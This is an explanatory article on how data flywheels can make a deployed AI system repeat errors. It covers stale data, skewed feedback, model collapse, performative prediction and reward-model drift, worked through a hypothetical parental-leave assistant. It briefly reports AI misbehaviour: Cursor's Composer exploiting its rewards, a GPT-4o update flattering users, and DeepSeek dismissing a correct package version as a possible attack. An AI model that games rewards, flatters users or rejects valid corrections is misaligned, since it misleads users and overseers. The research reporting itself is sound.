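# How stale data, biased feedback and success-only logs make a deployed AI system repeat its errors

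## How a deployed AI system learns from its own use

Many companies improve their AI products with records of how people use them. The company logs the system's answers and users' reactions, and engineers use part of that log to train or instruct the next version. Engineers call this cycle a data flywheel, or flywheel for short. A round is one full cycle, from serving a version to replacing it or updating its memory.

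A deployed AI system that learns from its own use can correct faults that nobody anticipated before launch, because real users ask questions that weren't in the tests. It can also repeat earlier mistakes, because each version learns partly from the previous version's output.

In a hypothetical case, a company runs an assistant that answers employees' questions about benefits. On 1 January the company raised paid parental leave from 12 weeks to 16. The assistant's document collection still contains the old policy page alongside the new one, and the logs hold several years of conversations in which "12 weeks" was the right answer. In February an employee asks how long the leave is, and the assistant answers 12 weeks.

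### One round

A round starts when the company releases a version to users and records what happens. The log usually holds much more than questions and answers. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes NVInfo, an internal assistant that the chip maker NVIDIA runs for more than 30,000 employees. Its log also stores the prompts, the intermediate search results, the model's reasoning trace and the time each component took. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings go to a second database, and a scheduled job collects new records from both databases every four hours. In the parental-leave case, the records would include the question, the answer, the outdated page it was based on and perhaps a rating.

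A person, an automatic test or another model must then identify which logged cases were successes. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which customer-support staff did this as they worked. Each worker saw two draft replies from the assistant, marked the better one, recorded whether they had used it, and noted any irrelevant or missing source documents. Unlike these workers, ordinary users often ask about subjects they don't know well enough to judge the answer.

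*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) measured how much the choice of judge matters. A small language model worked through 30 simulated tasks a day, a judge picked the attempts worth learning from, and the model was trained on them overnight. Kongsilp ran 127 of these simulations with different judges, some covering a simulated year. Models that judged their own work improved at first and then got worse. In one customer-service setting, the simulated customer saw only the conversation and could not check whether the agent had completed the task. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it kept for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Across 97 two-week runs on a shopping task, a larger share of failed attempts in the training material was associated with a worse final model (a rank correlation of −0.81, where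 −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering). The models were tiny by current standards and the users were simulated, so the exact figures may not carry over to large products. But real users are often unable to check an answer either, like an employee who is told "12 weeks" and says thank you because they have no reason to doubt it.

After the data are judged, filters screen them for privacy, safety, duplicates and balance as well as quality. The kept data are those that pass, and they are used to train the system or fill its memory. In Airbnb's pipeline, a filter based on a language model discarded 14.3% of the examples meant for the search components and 34.5% of those meant for the component that writes replies. The filtering seems to have helped, as the share of relevant documents that the search found rose from 67.0% to 70.8%.

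After using the kept data to update the system, the company tests the new version on stored questions and often in an A/B test, in which one random group of users gets the new version and another keeps the old one. If the results are good enough, the company releases the new version and starts recording its answers in the next log.

### Weights and memory

Saved data can affect a system's later answers in two ways. Engineers can retrain the model on the data, which changes its weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output. They can also store past cases as text, without changing the weights. When a similar question arrives, a search component retrieves the stored case and adds it to the prompt before the model answers. Airbnb's assistant used both methods. Its engineers retrained the models on staff feedback, and its knowledge base held past support cases alongside policies,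 guides and reservation data.

The routes differ in how fast they act and how easily someone can undo them. A stored case takes effect with the next similar question, and an administrator can find it and delete it. The weights change only at the next training run, and because there is no single entry to delete, engineers have to train again or return to an earlier version to undo the change. Removing the old policy page may therefore not be enough to correct the parental-leave assistant. Training on years of old conversations may have made "12 weeks" the likely answer even when the search returns nothing, and an approved exchange from last year may still be in memory.

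### How training uses the kept data

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on prompts paired with good answers. It adjusts the weights to make each answer more probable given its prompt, by minimising −log p(answer | prompt). This quantity does not depend on whether the answer is true, so if the kept data contains the answer "12 weeks", training makes that answer more likely even if it is wrong.

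Reinforcement learning needs only a score for each response, not a ready-made answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT writes responses to a prompt during training, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The choice and weighting of signals therefore shape the model's behaviour.

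People cannot rate millions of responses by hand, so companies train a reward model to predict how people would judge an answer. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, use a standard form. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns a score r for each response such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If a reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, it predicts an even chance that people prefer A. If A scores one point higher, the predicted chance is 73%, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. The score predicts preference, so a wrong answer that annotators like gets a high score. Nie and colleagues also used reward models to build data for supervised fine-tuning through rejection sampling. A model generates several responses to a real user's prompt, and only the highest-scoring one enters the training set, provided it clears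 a threshold.

Data are on-policy when the version of the model now in training produced them, and off-policy when an older version did. Off-policy data contain less information about the current version's mistakes. In a related experiment, Nie and colleagues trained two copies of one model, the first on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the second on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In an A/B test, the first copy scored 10.6% higher on how much active users engaged and 1.6% higher on how regularly people used the product. On-policy data can still contain an old error, such as the answer "12 weeks", if the current version repeated it this morning.

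### Three products that learn from their users

Composer is a coding model for Cursor, a programming tool in which an AI agent edits files and runs commands under the user's direction. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor built Composer 2.5 from the open weights of another model, Kimi 2.5, with further training on code and reinforcement learning in a simulated setting. Cursor also trained Composer on live use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026, according to Daily Dose of Data Science), describes a training round that took about five hours. Cursor collected billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with the current checkpoint (a saved state of the weights), turned users' reactions into rewards, updated the weights, ran its test suites and released the result. In A/B tests of Composer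 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also found ways to exploit its rewards. Cursor had earlier used a similar method for Tab, its code-completion model, which handled over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

Rounds can be this short because programmers usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. Someone who plans a leave around a wrong figure may not discover the error until months later. These accounts predate SpaceX's acquisition of Cursor, which Cursor (2026) announced in August. In November, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that Cursor had been renamed Grok Build.

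CharacterFlywheel is Meta's process for improving the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Its engineers started from Llama 3.1, Meta's open model, developed seven versions before the public launch in July 2024, and deployed eight afterwards, roughly one a month. In week-long A/B tests, seven of those eight showed higher engagement, by up to 8.8% for breadth (how regularly people used the characters) and 19.4% for depth (how much active users engaged). Version 12 was the exception. Depth fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its responses higher than its predecessor's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high figure. Engagement also doesn't measure accuracy. The last version before launch scored 50.5% on a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, against 68.0% for the Llama model it came from.

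OpenAI updated ChatGPT less often. Between May 2024 and May 2025 it released five major updates to GPT-4o, then the model behind the product, mostly to change its personality and helpfulness. Each update combined many adjustments that engineers had first tested separately. OpenAI ran candidate updates on stored test questions, had experienced staff try them, checked their safety and ran a small A/B test, in which users' ratings helped decide whether to launch. In April 2025 OpenAI also used those ratings as an additional reward signal in training an update. It withdrew that update within days because the model flattered and agreed with users too readily.

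### NVInfo, a working example

NVIDIA's assistant is an example of a round in which a team traces individual faults. A router first sends each question to one of seven specialised "experts", such as those for company policies, public holidays or the cafeteria menu. Other components rephrase the question for search, retrieve and rank documents, and write an answer with citations.

Shukla and colleagues collected 1,224 ratings, 729 positive and 495 negative. The assistant received about 2,000 distinct questions a week, so if that volume held over the three months of monitoring, employees rated roughly one answer in twenty. The team attributed 26 of the 495 complaints (5.25%) to the router. For instance, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the expert on public holidays instead of the one on policies. Bad rephrasing accounted for an estimated 3.2%, extrapolated from a manual review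 of 250 complaints. In one case, the rephrasing changed "RESS", NVIDIA's abbreviation for Real Estate & Site Services, to "Resource". The remaining 91.5% fell under "other errors", which the team did not try to fix in this round. Complaints about answers based on outdated documents would most likely be in that group.

For the router, the team used a language model as a judge to find misrouted questions. It flagged 140, of which 32 were actually misrouted, so about three-quarters of the flags were false alarms. The paper reports that the judge detected routing errors at a rate of 77%, which matches the share of false alarms in those counts. The team added the 32 corrections to 729 "original" samples and removed duplicates, leaving 685 examples, 60% for training and 40% for testing.

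The old router, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, scored 96% on the test and took 0.26 seconds per question. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 14% before fine-tuning and 96% after, taking 0.08 seconds per question. For rephrasing, the team picked four corrected examples and had a larger model generate 5,000 similar synthetic ones. A fine-tuned 8B model then scored 77.5%, compared with 73.8% for the old model, and cut the time from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds.

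The savings in size and speed are real, but the router's 96% score needs careful interpretation. The number of original samples, 729, is exactly the number of thumbs-up ratings. This suggests, though Shukla and colleagues do not state it, that the team counted the old router's choice as correct wherever the user had approved the answer. If so, the old router supplied about 96% of the labels in its own test (729 of 761 before duplicates were removed), which largely determined its score. The test would then mainly show that the small router reproduces the large one's decisions, including any wrong ones that users happened to approve.

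### Three ways to keep answering "12 weeks"

The invented benefits assistant can go wrong in the same manner, and there are three distinct mechanisms by which its old answer can survive the new rule:

- **Outdated data:** old policy pages and old conversations lead the assistant to answer "12 weeks" again, and the log stores that answer under today's date.
- **Skewed feedback:** employees who have not heard of the change approve the answer, while most of those who later discover the mistake never go back to rate it.
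- **Success-only logs:** the filter keeps the approved "12 weeks" conversations and drops the complaints, so the next version trains on the answer without the evidence against it.

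## When an error grows, persists or dies out from round to round

In all three cases, whether the old answer becomes more common depends largely on whether the company keeps a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Suppose 1,000 employees ask about parental leave. The assistant wrongly tells 200 of them "12 weeks" and correctly tells the other 800 "16 weeks". The filter keeps 60% of the wrong answers and 50% of the right ones, perhaps because employees who haven't heard of the change approve the familiar figure more readily. That leaves 120 wrong answers and 400 right ones. If the next version answers in the same proportions as this training data, it will be wrong 23% of the time instead of 20%.

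### The odds model

A small model extends this calculation to many rounds. It is an illustration, not a description of a real product. Let e be the share of wrong answers on a topic, and let k be the rate at which the filter keeps wrong answers divided by the rate at which it keeps right ones. In the example, k = 60/50 = 1.2. If the next version copies its kept data, then

e_next = k·e / (k·e + 1 − e).

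The pattern is easier to see in the odds, e/(1−e), the number of wrong answers per right answer, because each round multiplies them by k. The odds start at 0.25, and ten rounds at k = 1.2 multiply them by about 6.2, to 1.55, which means 61% of answers are wrong. Each round adds less than five percentage points to the error rate, so a team that only compares each version with the previous one could miss the trend.

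At k = 0.8, the same ten rounds reduce the error from 20% to under 3%. At k = 1, it stays at 20%. A stricter filter doesn't necessarily help, because only the ratio of the two keep rates matters. Keeping 6% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones has the same effect as keeping 60% and 50%.

Now suppose that a share g of the training data consists of correct answers on the same topic, which someone has checked independently of the flywheel. The rest is kept data, so

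e_next = (1 − g) · k·e / (k·e + 1 − e).

For k above 1, the error settles where e_next equals e, at

e = ((1 − g)k − 1) / (k − 1),

provided this number is positive. Once g exceeds 1 − 1/k, the error shrinks towards zero instead. While errors are rare, each wrong answer leads to about (1 − g)k wrong answers in the next round, and the error dies out if that number is below one. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate what share of a population must be immune to stop an infection from spreading.

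With k = 1.2 and a starting error of 20%, the model gives these results:

| Checked share g | Error after ten rounds | Error in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 61% | 100% |
| 5% | 42% | 70% |
| 10% | 27% | 40% |
| 20% | 10% | 0% |

The threshold here is about 17%. It rises to 33% at k = 1.5 and 50% at k = 2. Even above the threshold, the error can decline slowly, as the last row shows.

The result also depends on the checked answers being right. If the company instead fills the 20% share with unfiltered answers from the first version, one in five of which is wrong, the error settles at about 37% rather than vanishing.

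The model leaves out a lot. A real system may depart from its data by working out the right answer from related examples, or by giving the most common answer even more often than it appears in the data. Engineers usually continue training from existing weights and cover many topics at once, so a single round may change an answer less than the formula predicts. The value of k can change as employees hear about the new rule. The model also ignores chance and assumes that the right answer stays fixed.

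### When people choose the training data

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) derived the same multiplication for a more general case in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They started from image generators such as Midjourney, which shows four pictures for each request and lets the user pick one to enlarge. In their mathematical model, a user sees K outputs and chooses one, with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is a score for how much people like that output. The next version trains only on the chosen outputs.

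As K grows large, each round multiplies an output's share by exp(r), then rescales all shares so that they add up to one. This multiplies the odds between two outputs by k, where k is the exponential of the difference in their scores. A k of 1.2 needs a difference of only 0.18. Under the preference formula in the previous section, people would then choose the wrong answer over the right one in 55% of direct comparisons. With two candidates instead of many, selection is weaker, and the error would reach 38% rather than 61% after ten rounds.

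Ferbach and colleagues proved that a model repeatedly retrained on the outputs people prefer, without outside data, ends up producing only the best-liked outputs. The same process can improve a product if people prefer right answers, because it then removes wrong ones.

Researchers tested the idea on a generator of small pictures in ten classes. In each round it produced 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500, favouring those that a separate classifier recognised as airplanes. Over ten rounds the output collapsed to airplanes. In another test they favoured images that the classifier was confident about, whatever their class. The mix of classes still became more and more uneven, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. When real pictures made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even, and the average score still rose before levelling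 off.

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) modelled people's preferences as drifting towards whatever the system shows, instead of assuming they stay fixed. Without outside data, an output with a large enough head start eventually displaces all the others, an effect they call "winner lock-in". In one simulation, airplanes rose from about 10% of images to over 95% in 20 rounds. When the simulated users initially preferred cats, cats took over instead.

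The classes stayed nearly even when 90% of each training batch came from the original picture collection. Wei and colleagues also proved that enough outside data leads to a single stable outcome, regardless of the starting point. However, their proof doesn't cover this experiment. At the strength of preference they used, the proof applies only if less than one part in ten billion of the data is model-made, and the experiment used 10%. They describe the constants in the proof as worst-case values, and the experiment suggests that much less outside data is enough in practice.

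The choice of outside data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four threatened classes to keep at least 8% of the output. Outside data spread evenly over all classes failed to achieve this even when it made up half of each batch. A mix chosen to protect those four classes achieved it with one-third of each batch, at a slightly higher total cost because pictures of those classes were expensive in the simulation. Similarly, g in the odds model includes only checked answers on the same topic as the error, so a thousand verified answers about public holidays may do nothing to correct errors about parental leave.

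Deliberate manipulation raises the requirement further. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data failed to protect an image generator from users who chose outputs to mislead it. Similarly, in the odds model, the checked share would have to exceed 80% at k = 5.

### When a judge checks the outputs

A good verifier can bring k below 1 without any new data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) compared training on unselected model outputs with training on outputs that a verifier had approved. Without selection, a model trained on 10 million samples, 50 times the size of the generator's original training set, was still worse than the generator. More accurate selection improved the results.

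When an imperfect verifier selects a model's training data, the verifier's own errors persist in the model. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied training each new version on only the outputs that a verifier accepted. In a regression problem that could be solved exactly, the estimates improved at first and then converged to the value built into the verifier, whether or not that value was correct. A stricter verifier changed the speed of convergence but not the end point.

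The early gains can be large. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own filtered output. Its digits ended up looking comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Retraining without the filter ruined the output. The improvement was possible because the verifier that did the filtering added information the generator lacked. A verifier with the wrong length for parental leave, 12 weeks, would remove many of the benefits assistant's other mistakes but approve this one every time.

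### When chance alone causes the loss

Errors can also spread even when nothing favors them. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) studied models trained on the unselected output of earlier models. They call the resulting decline model collapse. Rare content disappears first, and later the outputs become much less varied.

Random sampling is enough to cause this. An answer that makes up 0.1% of a version's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000, and if it is, a successor that learns only from that sample cannot recover it. If each generation trains only on a finite sample of the previous one's output, eventually only one answer remains. An answer's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so "12 weeks" would be the one left one time in five. With 1,000 samples per round, it would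 take about 1,000 rounds on average to get down to a single answer. Selection is the more urgent problem for common answers, since at k = 1.2 it makes "12 weeks" the majority answer within ten rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues also fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters over several generations, training each new model on text generated by the previous one. Later generations became worse at predicting real text when their training data included none of the original text, but the decline was minor when it included a random 10% of the original. The models given that 10% also made twice as many passes over their data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original text.

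In these experiments each new dataset largely replaces the last. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested what happens when developers keep the old data and add to it. They trained series of small language models on simple children's stories. Prediction error on test stories rose with every generation when each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, but stayed level or fell when they were added to all the earlier data. Keeping the old data also limited the damage in models that generate molecules and faces, although the face generator still slowly worsened and stopped producing details such as glasses.

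A simplified version with linear models explains the difference. Every generation adds random noise. With replacement, all of it carries over, and the error grows in proportion to the number of generations. With accumulation, the batch from generation i is only one part in i of the data, so its noise adds 1/i² as much to the error as it would with replacement. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. The error still grows without limit if the dataset grows equally fast but each generation replaces all of it with new synthetic data, because the contributions then shrink only as 1/i.

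This result applies to random errors, not errors that a filter favours. If the benefits company adds each round's kept data to all earlier data in equal batches, the odds model with k = 1.2 gives 27% wrong answers after ten rounds, compared with 61% if new data replaces the old. The error rate would take more than 10,000 rounds to reach 61%, but it never stops growing. Adding to the old data also keeps the conversations in which "12 weeks" was right.

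*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) studies a bell curve estimated repeatedly from a mixture of real and generated data. Any fixed share of real data above zero prevents collapse, and so does a share that shrinks slowly enough, although the estimates converge more slowly when the share is small. Without selection, therefore, there is no minimum share comparable to the 17% in the odds model.

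However, *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which collapse persisted even when training mixed real and synthetic data. Researchers also define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that keeps growing, whereas *Beyond Model Collapse* uses the term whenever a new model performs worse than the one that generated its data. A product could avoid collapse in the narrower sense and still be permanently worse than it would have been with real data alone.

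### When predictions change what happens

A deployed system can also change the events it later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and so charges the applicant a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative.

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which a bank's forecasts affect default rates. With illustrative numbers, suppose a group's default rate is 70% when nobody acts on a forecast, and rises by 0.2 percentage points for every point by which the forecast exceeds 50%. The first model predicts 70%, and when the bank acts on this, the rate becomes 74%. A retrained model predicts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the forecast and the rate both converge to 75%. The forecast then matches the outcomes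 exactly, so a test on current data shows no error, even though acting on the forecasts has added five points to the rate. They call such a model performatively stable because retraining no longer changes it.

They proved that retraining converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, γ measures how steeply the training loss curves upwards around its minimum, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle. For example, a navigation app that sends all drivers down the road it predicts will be clearer can congest that road, then send them all down the other one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that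 such jumps are common when a decision depends on whether a prediction crosses a threshold, and that there may then be no stable model.

Retraining can also converge to a bad model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the only stable model has the highest possible loss on the data it produces. The convergence theorem assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single minimum, which large neural networks don't have, so we can't use it to show that retraining a chatbot on data from its own use is safe.

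*Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) considers the case where at least a share α of the data doesn't depend on the model. The multiplier then falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ, just as checked data reduce k to (1 − g)k in the odds model. If 20% of the data are independent, the rest can respond up to 25% more strongly to the model before retraining may fail to converge. But independent data can change too, and after a large change the stable model may be far from the old one.

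The benefits assistant could become performative if employees act on its answers. Some would return to work after 12 weeks because of those answers, and the company's attendance records would show many 12-week leaves. If a later version used those records as evidence, they would support the old figure.

### Meta's emoji experiment

An error can also grow in a way that people can miss if they judge only the final answers. To reduce emoji use by Meta's AI characters, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so it couldn't reward them directly. The average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 steps of reinforcement learning.

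Nie and colleagues traced the rise to emojis in the conversation history of the training prompts, since language models tend to continue in the style of earlier turns. The experiment rules out a direct reward for emojis, but the reward model might still have given higher scores to a chatty tone that often comes with them. A comparison run without emojis in the history would help separate these explanations.

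In the odds model, then, a filter's keep rates may not give the true value of k. A filter that cannot detect emojis does not directly favor them, which would suggest k = 1 and no growth. A team can estimate k more realistically by measuring the error in two successive versions and dividing the new odds by the old.

Meta's engineers began to clean the prompts as well as the answers. They ran a program that removed many repetitions of overused phrases such as "OMG" from both the fine-tuning data and the reinforcement-learning prompts, and the phrases became 60% less frequent in live conversations. Emoji use had also risen sharply in versions 11 and 12 of the product. It returned to more moderate levels in versions 13 to 15, after the team changed its instructions to annotators and the mix of training data.

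## How outdated data enter the training cycle and renew themselves

Stored data can go out of date in three ways, and each needs a different repair. The facts may have changed since the system logged a conversation, for example if the company has since raised parental leave to 16 weeks. The model may have changed, in which case the logs show the faults of a version nobody uses any more. Or the standard for judging answers may have changed, in which case a reward model trained on last year's ratings still applies last year's preferences.

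A record can be outdated in one way but not in another. For example, a three-year-old conversation about a holiday rule that still applies is off-policy, but the information in it is still correct.

### Giving old records less weight

Suppose the benefits assistant has 12 months of logs, spread evenly, and the leave rule changed one month ago. Even if every answer since then has been right, 11 of the 12 months of logs, or 92%, reflect the old rule. A version that copied these proportions would answer with the old figure, "12 weeks", eleven times out of twelve.

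One remedy is to give recent records more weight. If a record's weight halves with each month of age, a record that is t months old has a weight of 2^−t. The drawback is that a whole year of logs then counts for only as much as 1.44 months of brand-new records. The last month contributes 0.72 of that, so the new rule now has half the weight.

A different half-life (the time in which a record loses half its weight) shifts the balance between the two effects:

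| Half-life | Weight of the new rule after one month | Total weight, in months of new logs |
|---|---|---|
| No age weighting | 8% | 12 |
| 6 months | 15% | 6.5 |
| 3 months | 22% | 4.1 |
| 1 month | 50% | 1.4 |
| 1 week | 95% | 0.3 |

A short half-life does the most harm on rare topics. If employees ask about adoption leave ten times a year, a half-life of one month gives those ten conversations the combined weight of 1.2 new ones, even though the leave rule never changed. A single half-life for all topics discounts stable facts as quickly as ones that have changed.

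### Why an old answer can carry a new date

The calculation above assumed that every answer in the last month was right. That's optimistic, because the assistant learned from the older logs and may well have kept giving the answer "12 weeks". When an employee accepts that answer, the system logs it under the current date.

Suppose 80% of last month's answers were wrong. With a half-life of one month, the new rule then gets 10% of the weight instead of 50%, because most of the newest records, which carry the most weight, repeat the old figure. If the assistant continues like this for a year, every record in the 12-month log will be newer than the rule, so deleting everything from before the change would remove nothing.

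In the odds model, age weighting does not change k among records of the same date, because right and wrong answers logged on the same day get the same weight, which cancels out of their ratio. Age weighting only reduces the influence of records from before the change.

The company therefore needs to track the period in which a fact was valid as well as the time the system recorded it, and some databases store both. The benefits company could store, with each answer, the policy page it relied on and that page's version. Once the new policy took effect, engineers could find every answer based on the old page, including this morning's, and correct or remove it. They could also keep old answers that are still right, such as a reply to someone who asked how long the leave was last year.

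This works less well when the old figure comes from the model's weights, because there is no page to trace. The team would have to search the logs by topic and compare each answer with the current rule. Cases stored in an agent's memory and questions in a test set also need validity dates.

Recently collected web data can contain old facts. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) compared the date that developers give for a model's training data with the date its knowledge reflects. They collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023 and measured how well each model predicted each version. They took the month a model predicted best as its effective cutoff.

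The RedPajama models had a Wikipedia copy from March 2023 in their training data, but they best predicted article versions from 2019. FalconRW was trained on web pages collected up to February 2023, but its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was around January 2020. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, so the Wikipedia content came from copies of articles elsewhere on the web.

Cheng and colleagues searched nearly four trillion tokens of training data for the cause. They found that new web collections contained a good deal of old text. The programs developers use to remove duplicates can also miss slightly different versions of a page, leaving the old version in alongside the new one. By contrast, models trained on the Pile, a dataset that counts a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times, predicted the March 2020 versions best. The extra weight given to one well-dated source seems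 to have overcome the effect of the scattered older copies, which suggests a remedy.

These findings cover only one step of the cycle, in which old text enters new training data. Websites made the copies of that text, and the study did not test whether a model's answers later added to them.

### When the logs come from an older model

Logs from an older version contain less information about the current version's mistakes, and they can also cause overcorrection. If users complained that version 1 wrote too much, training on those complaints may make version 2's answers short enough. Training version 3 on the same complaints would push it towards even shorter answers than users wanted.

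Jackson and colleagues give a similar reason for producing a new Cursor checkpoint about every five hours. At that pace, all or nearly all the reactions are to the model currently being trained. Even then, the signal is noisy and requires large batches. They argue that off-policy data would make training harder and increase the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps, but they report no experiment comparing it with on-policy data.

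In Meta's comparison, described earlier, prompts from the latest version's traffic beat older ones by 10.6% in engagement depth. Nie and colleagues' reinforcement learning setup helps explain the gain. It kept the conversation so far fixed and trained the model only on its next reply. Older prompts contained replies written by an older version, so the model was trained to continue conversations that would have gone differently with the current version.

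The comparison can't separate the model's age from the conversation's age. Prompts from earlier versions were also written earlier, so part of the gain may come from keeping up with what users currently talk about. Either way, fresh traffic was more useful for this product. Meta's engineers also rebuilt their rejection-sampling data from the most recent traffic with each model update.

### When the judge is out of date

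Fresh logs don't help much if an outdated reward model decides which answers to keep. Nie and colleagues measured how well reward models coped with newer data. They trained four in succession, each on all the human comparisons collected up to a certain date between September and December 2024. They then tested each one on four batches of comparisons. The scores below show how often the reward model preferred the same response as the annotator, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve:

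| Newest data in training | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

These are static comparisons, in which annotators judged replies in finished conversations. The September reward model matched their choices 72.5% of the time on its own batch but only 56% to 58% on the next three. In a second set of tests, annotators compared replies while chatting with the characters. The same reward model scored 0.608 on its own batch and between 0.50 and 0.51 on later ones, hardly better than chance.

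The drop in the table, however, more likely came from new kinds of conversation and reply in each batch than from a gradual change in taste. The older reward models had probably not been trained on such examples. The September model lost about two-thirds of its advantage over guessing within one month, and its scores on the next two batches stayed at about that level. The newer reward models also scored as well as the September model, or nearly as well, on the September batch. If annotators had begun to prefer what they used to reject, training on their new choices should have lowered those scores. Nie and colleagues see each batch as a fairly distinct set of preferences, and attribute the lack of conflict between batches to keeping the annotators' instructions largely the same.

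Meta's measurements show that a reward model can become unreliable within weeks even when the standard stays nearly constant. Retraining fixed this each time. For example, adding the December batch raised accuracy on that batch from 0.619 to 0.742 but required a new round of human comparisons.

A real change of standard is harder to repair because the old comparisons become wrong, not just incomplete. Last year, annotators for the benefits assistant correctly preferred "12 weeks" to "16 weeks". A reward model trained on their choices may now score the wrong answer higher. If the scores differ by one point and selection works as in the model by Ferbach and colleagues with many candidates, k is about 2.7, and checked answers would have to make up more than 63% of the training data to eliminate the error. Adding new comparisons to the old ones would leave the reward model with contradictory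 examples, so the company would also have to find and remove the old ones.

### Outdated code as a measurable case

Staleness is easier to measure in software than in most fields because maintainers of code libraries publish dated releases. They also mark some functions as deprecated, meaning the functions still work but developers should stop using them, usually because a later release will remove them. PyTorch, a machine learning library, deprecated `torch.gels` in 2019 in favour of `torch.lstsq`, which it deprecated in 2021 in favour of `torch.linalg.lstsq`.

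In *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models keep up when libraries deprecate functions. They collected 145 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight Python libraries, and found 28,125 pieces of public code that used one or the other. They cut off each piece just before the line containing the function and asked seven models to continue it. Between 9% and 23% of the continuations used one of the two functions, and about 25% to 37% of those used the deprecated one.

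The surrounding code mattered far more than the choice of model. The deprecated function appeared in 70% to 90% of these continuations when the original author had used it, but in only 9% to 18% when the author had used the replacement. The overall rate of deprecated use therefore depends on the mix of test cases, about a third of which came from outdated code.

Old code could therefore renew itself when a developer opens an old file, accepts a suggestion that matches it, and saves the change. The project's history then contains a deprecated function under a new date, just as the benefits assistant's log contains a new "12 weeks". Small changes seem to be the hardest for models to learn. PyTorch moved several functions to a new location without changing how they work, and for that library the models used the deprecated version roughly 50% to 70% of the time.

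The seven models are old now, and the largest was GPT-3.5. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, tested two much newer models as coding agents, which can run commands and look things up. They gave them 60 tasks, each three times, without saying which outside packages to use. They counted a choice as stale if it ruled out the package's latest release. Claude Opus 5.5 made a stale choice in 29% of the runs that used the relevant package, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%.

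The rate of stale choices varied widely by kind of package. For GitHub Actions, a system that runs tests and other routine jobs, both agents chose stale versions in all 30 runs. They wrote version numbers from memory, such as version 4 of a common component whose latest release was 7.0.1. Neither agent made a stale choice in any run for Python and JavaScript packages, where they mostly used installation commands that fetch the latest release. The weights contained old information in both cases, but it did little harm when the agent looked up the current version.

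The agents sometimes picked an older release on purpose because the latest one didn't work with the rest of the project. Lookups occasionally failed, for example when DeepSeek searched an outdated index.

Sharma and colleagues then added a program that compares each chosen version with the official package registry, blocks outdated ones and names the latest release. With this check, Opus ended on the latest release in 39 of 42 stale runs and DeepSeek in 52 of 54. In 9 of DeepSeek's 30 GitHub Actions runs, its written reasoning described the correction as a possible attack because the release was newer than its training data. In one case it concluded that "v7 doesn't exist". DeepSeek sometimes accepted the correction after checking further. A model that reasons this way would be unreliable for grading logged answers, because it might reject correct ones for being new.

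Access to current documentation also helped in *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026), which gave programs a lenient score that accepted deprecated functions and a strict score that did not. A method based on memory reached 74% on the lenient score but was 29 percentage points lower on the strict one. The gap was under 4 points for a method that retrieved documents for the right version.

This work and the two studies before it measured how a model's old knowledge affects the code it writes. None of them tested whether that code influences a later model.

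### Older libraries and popular languages

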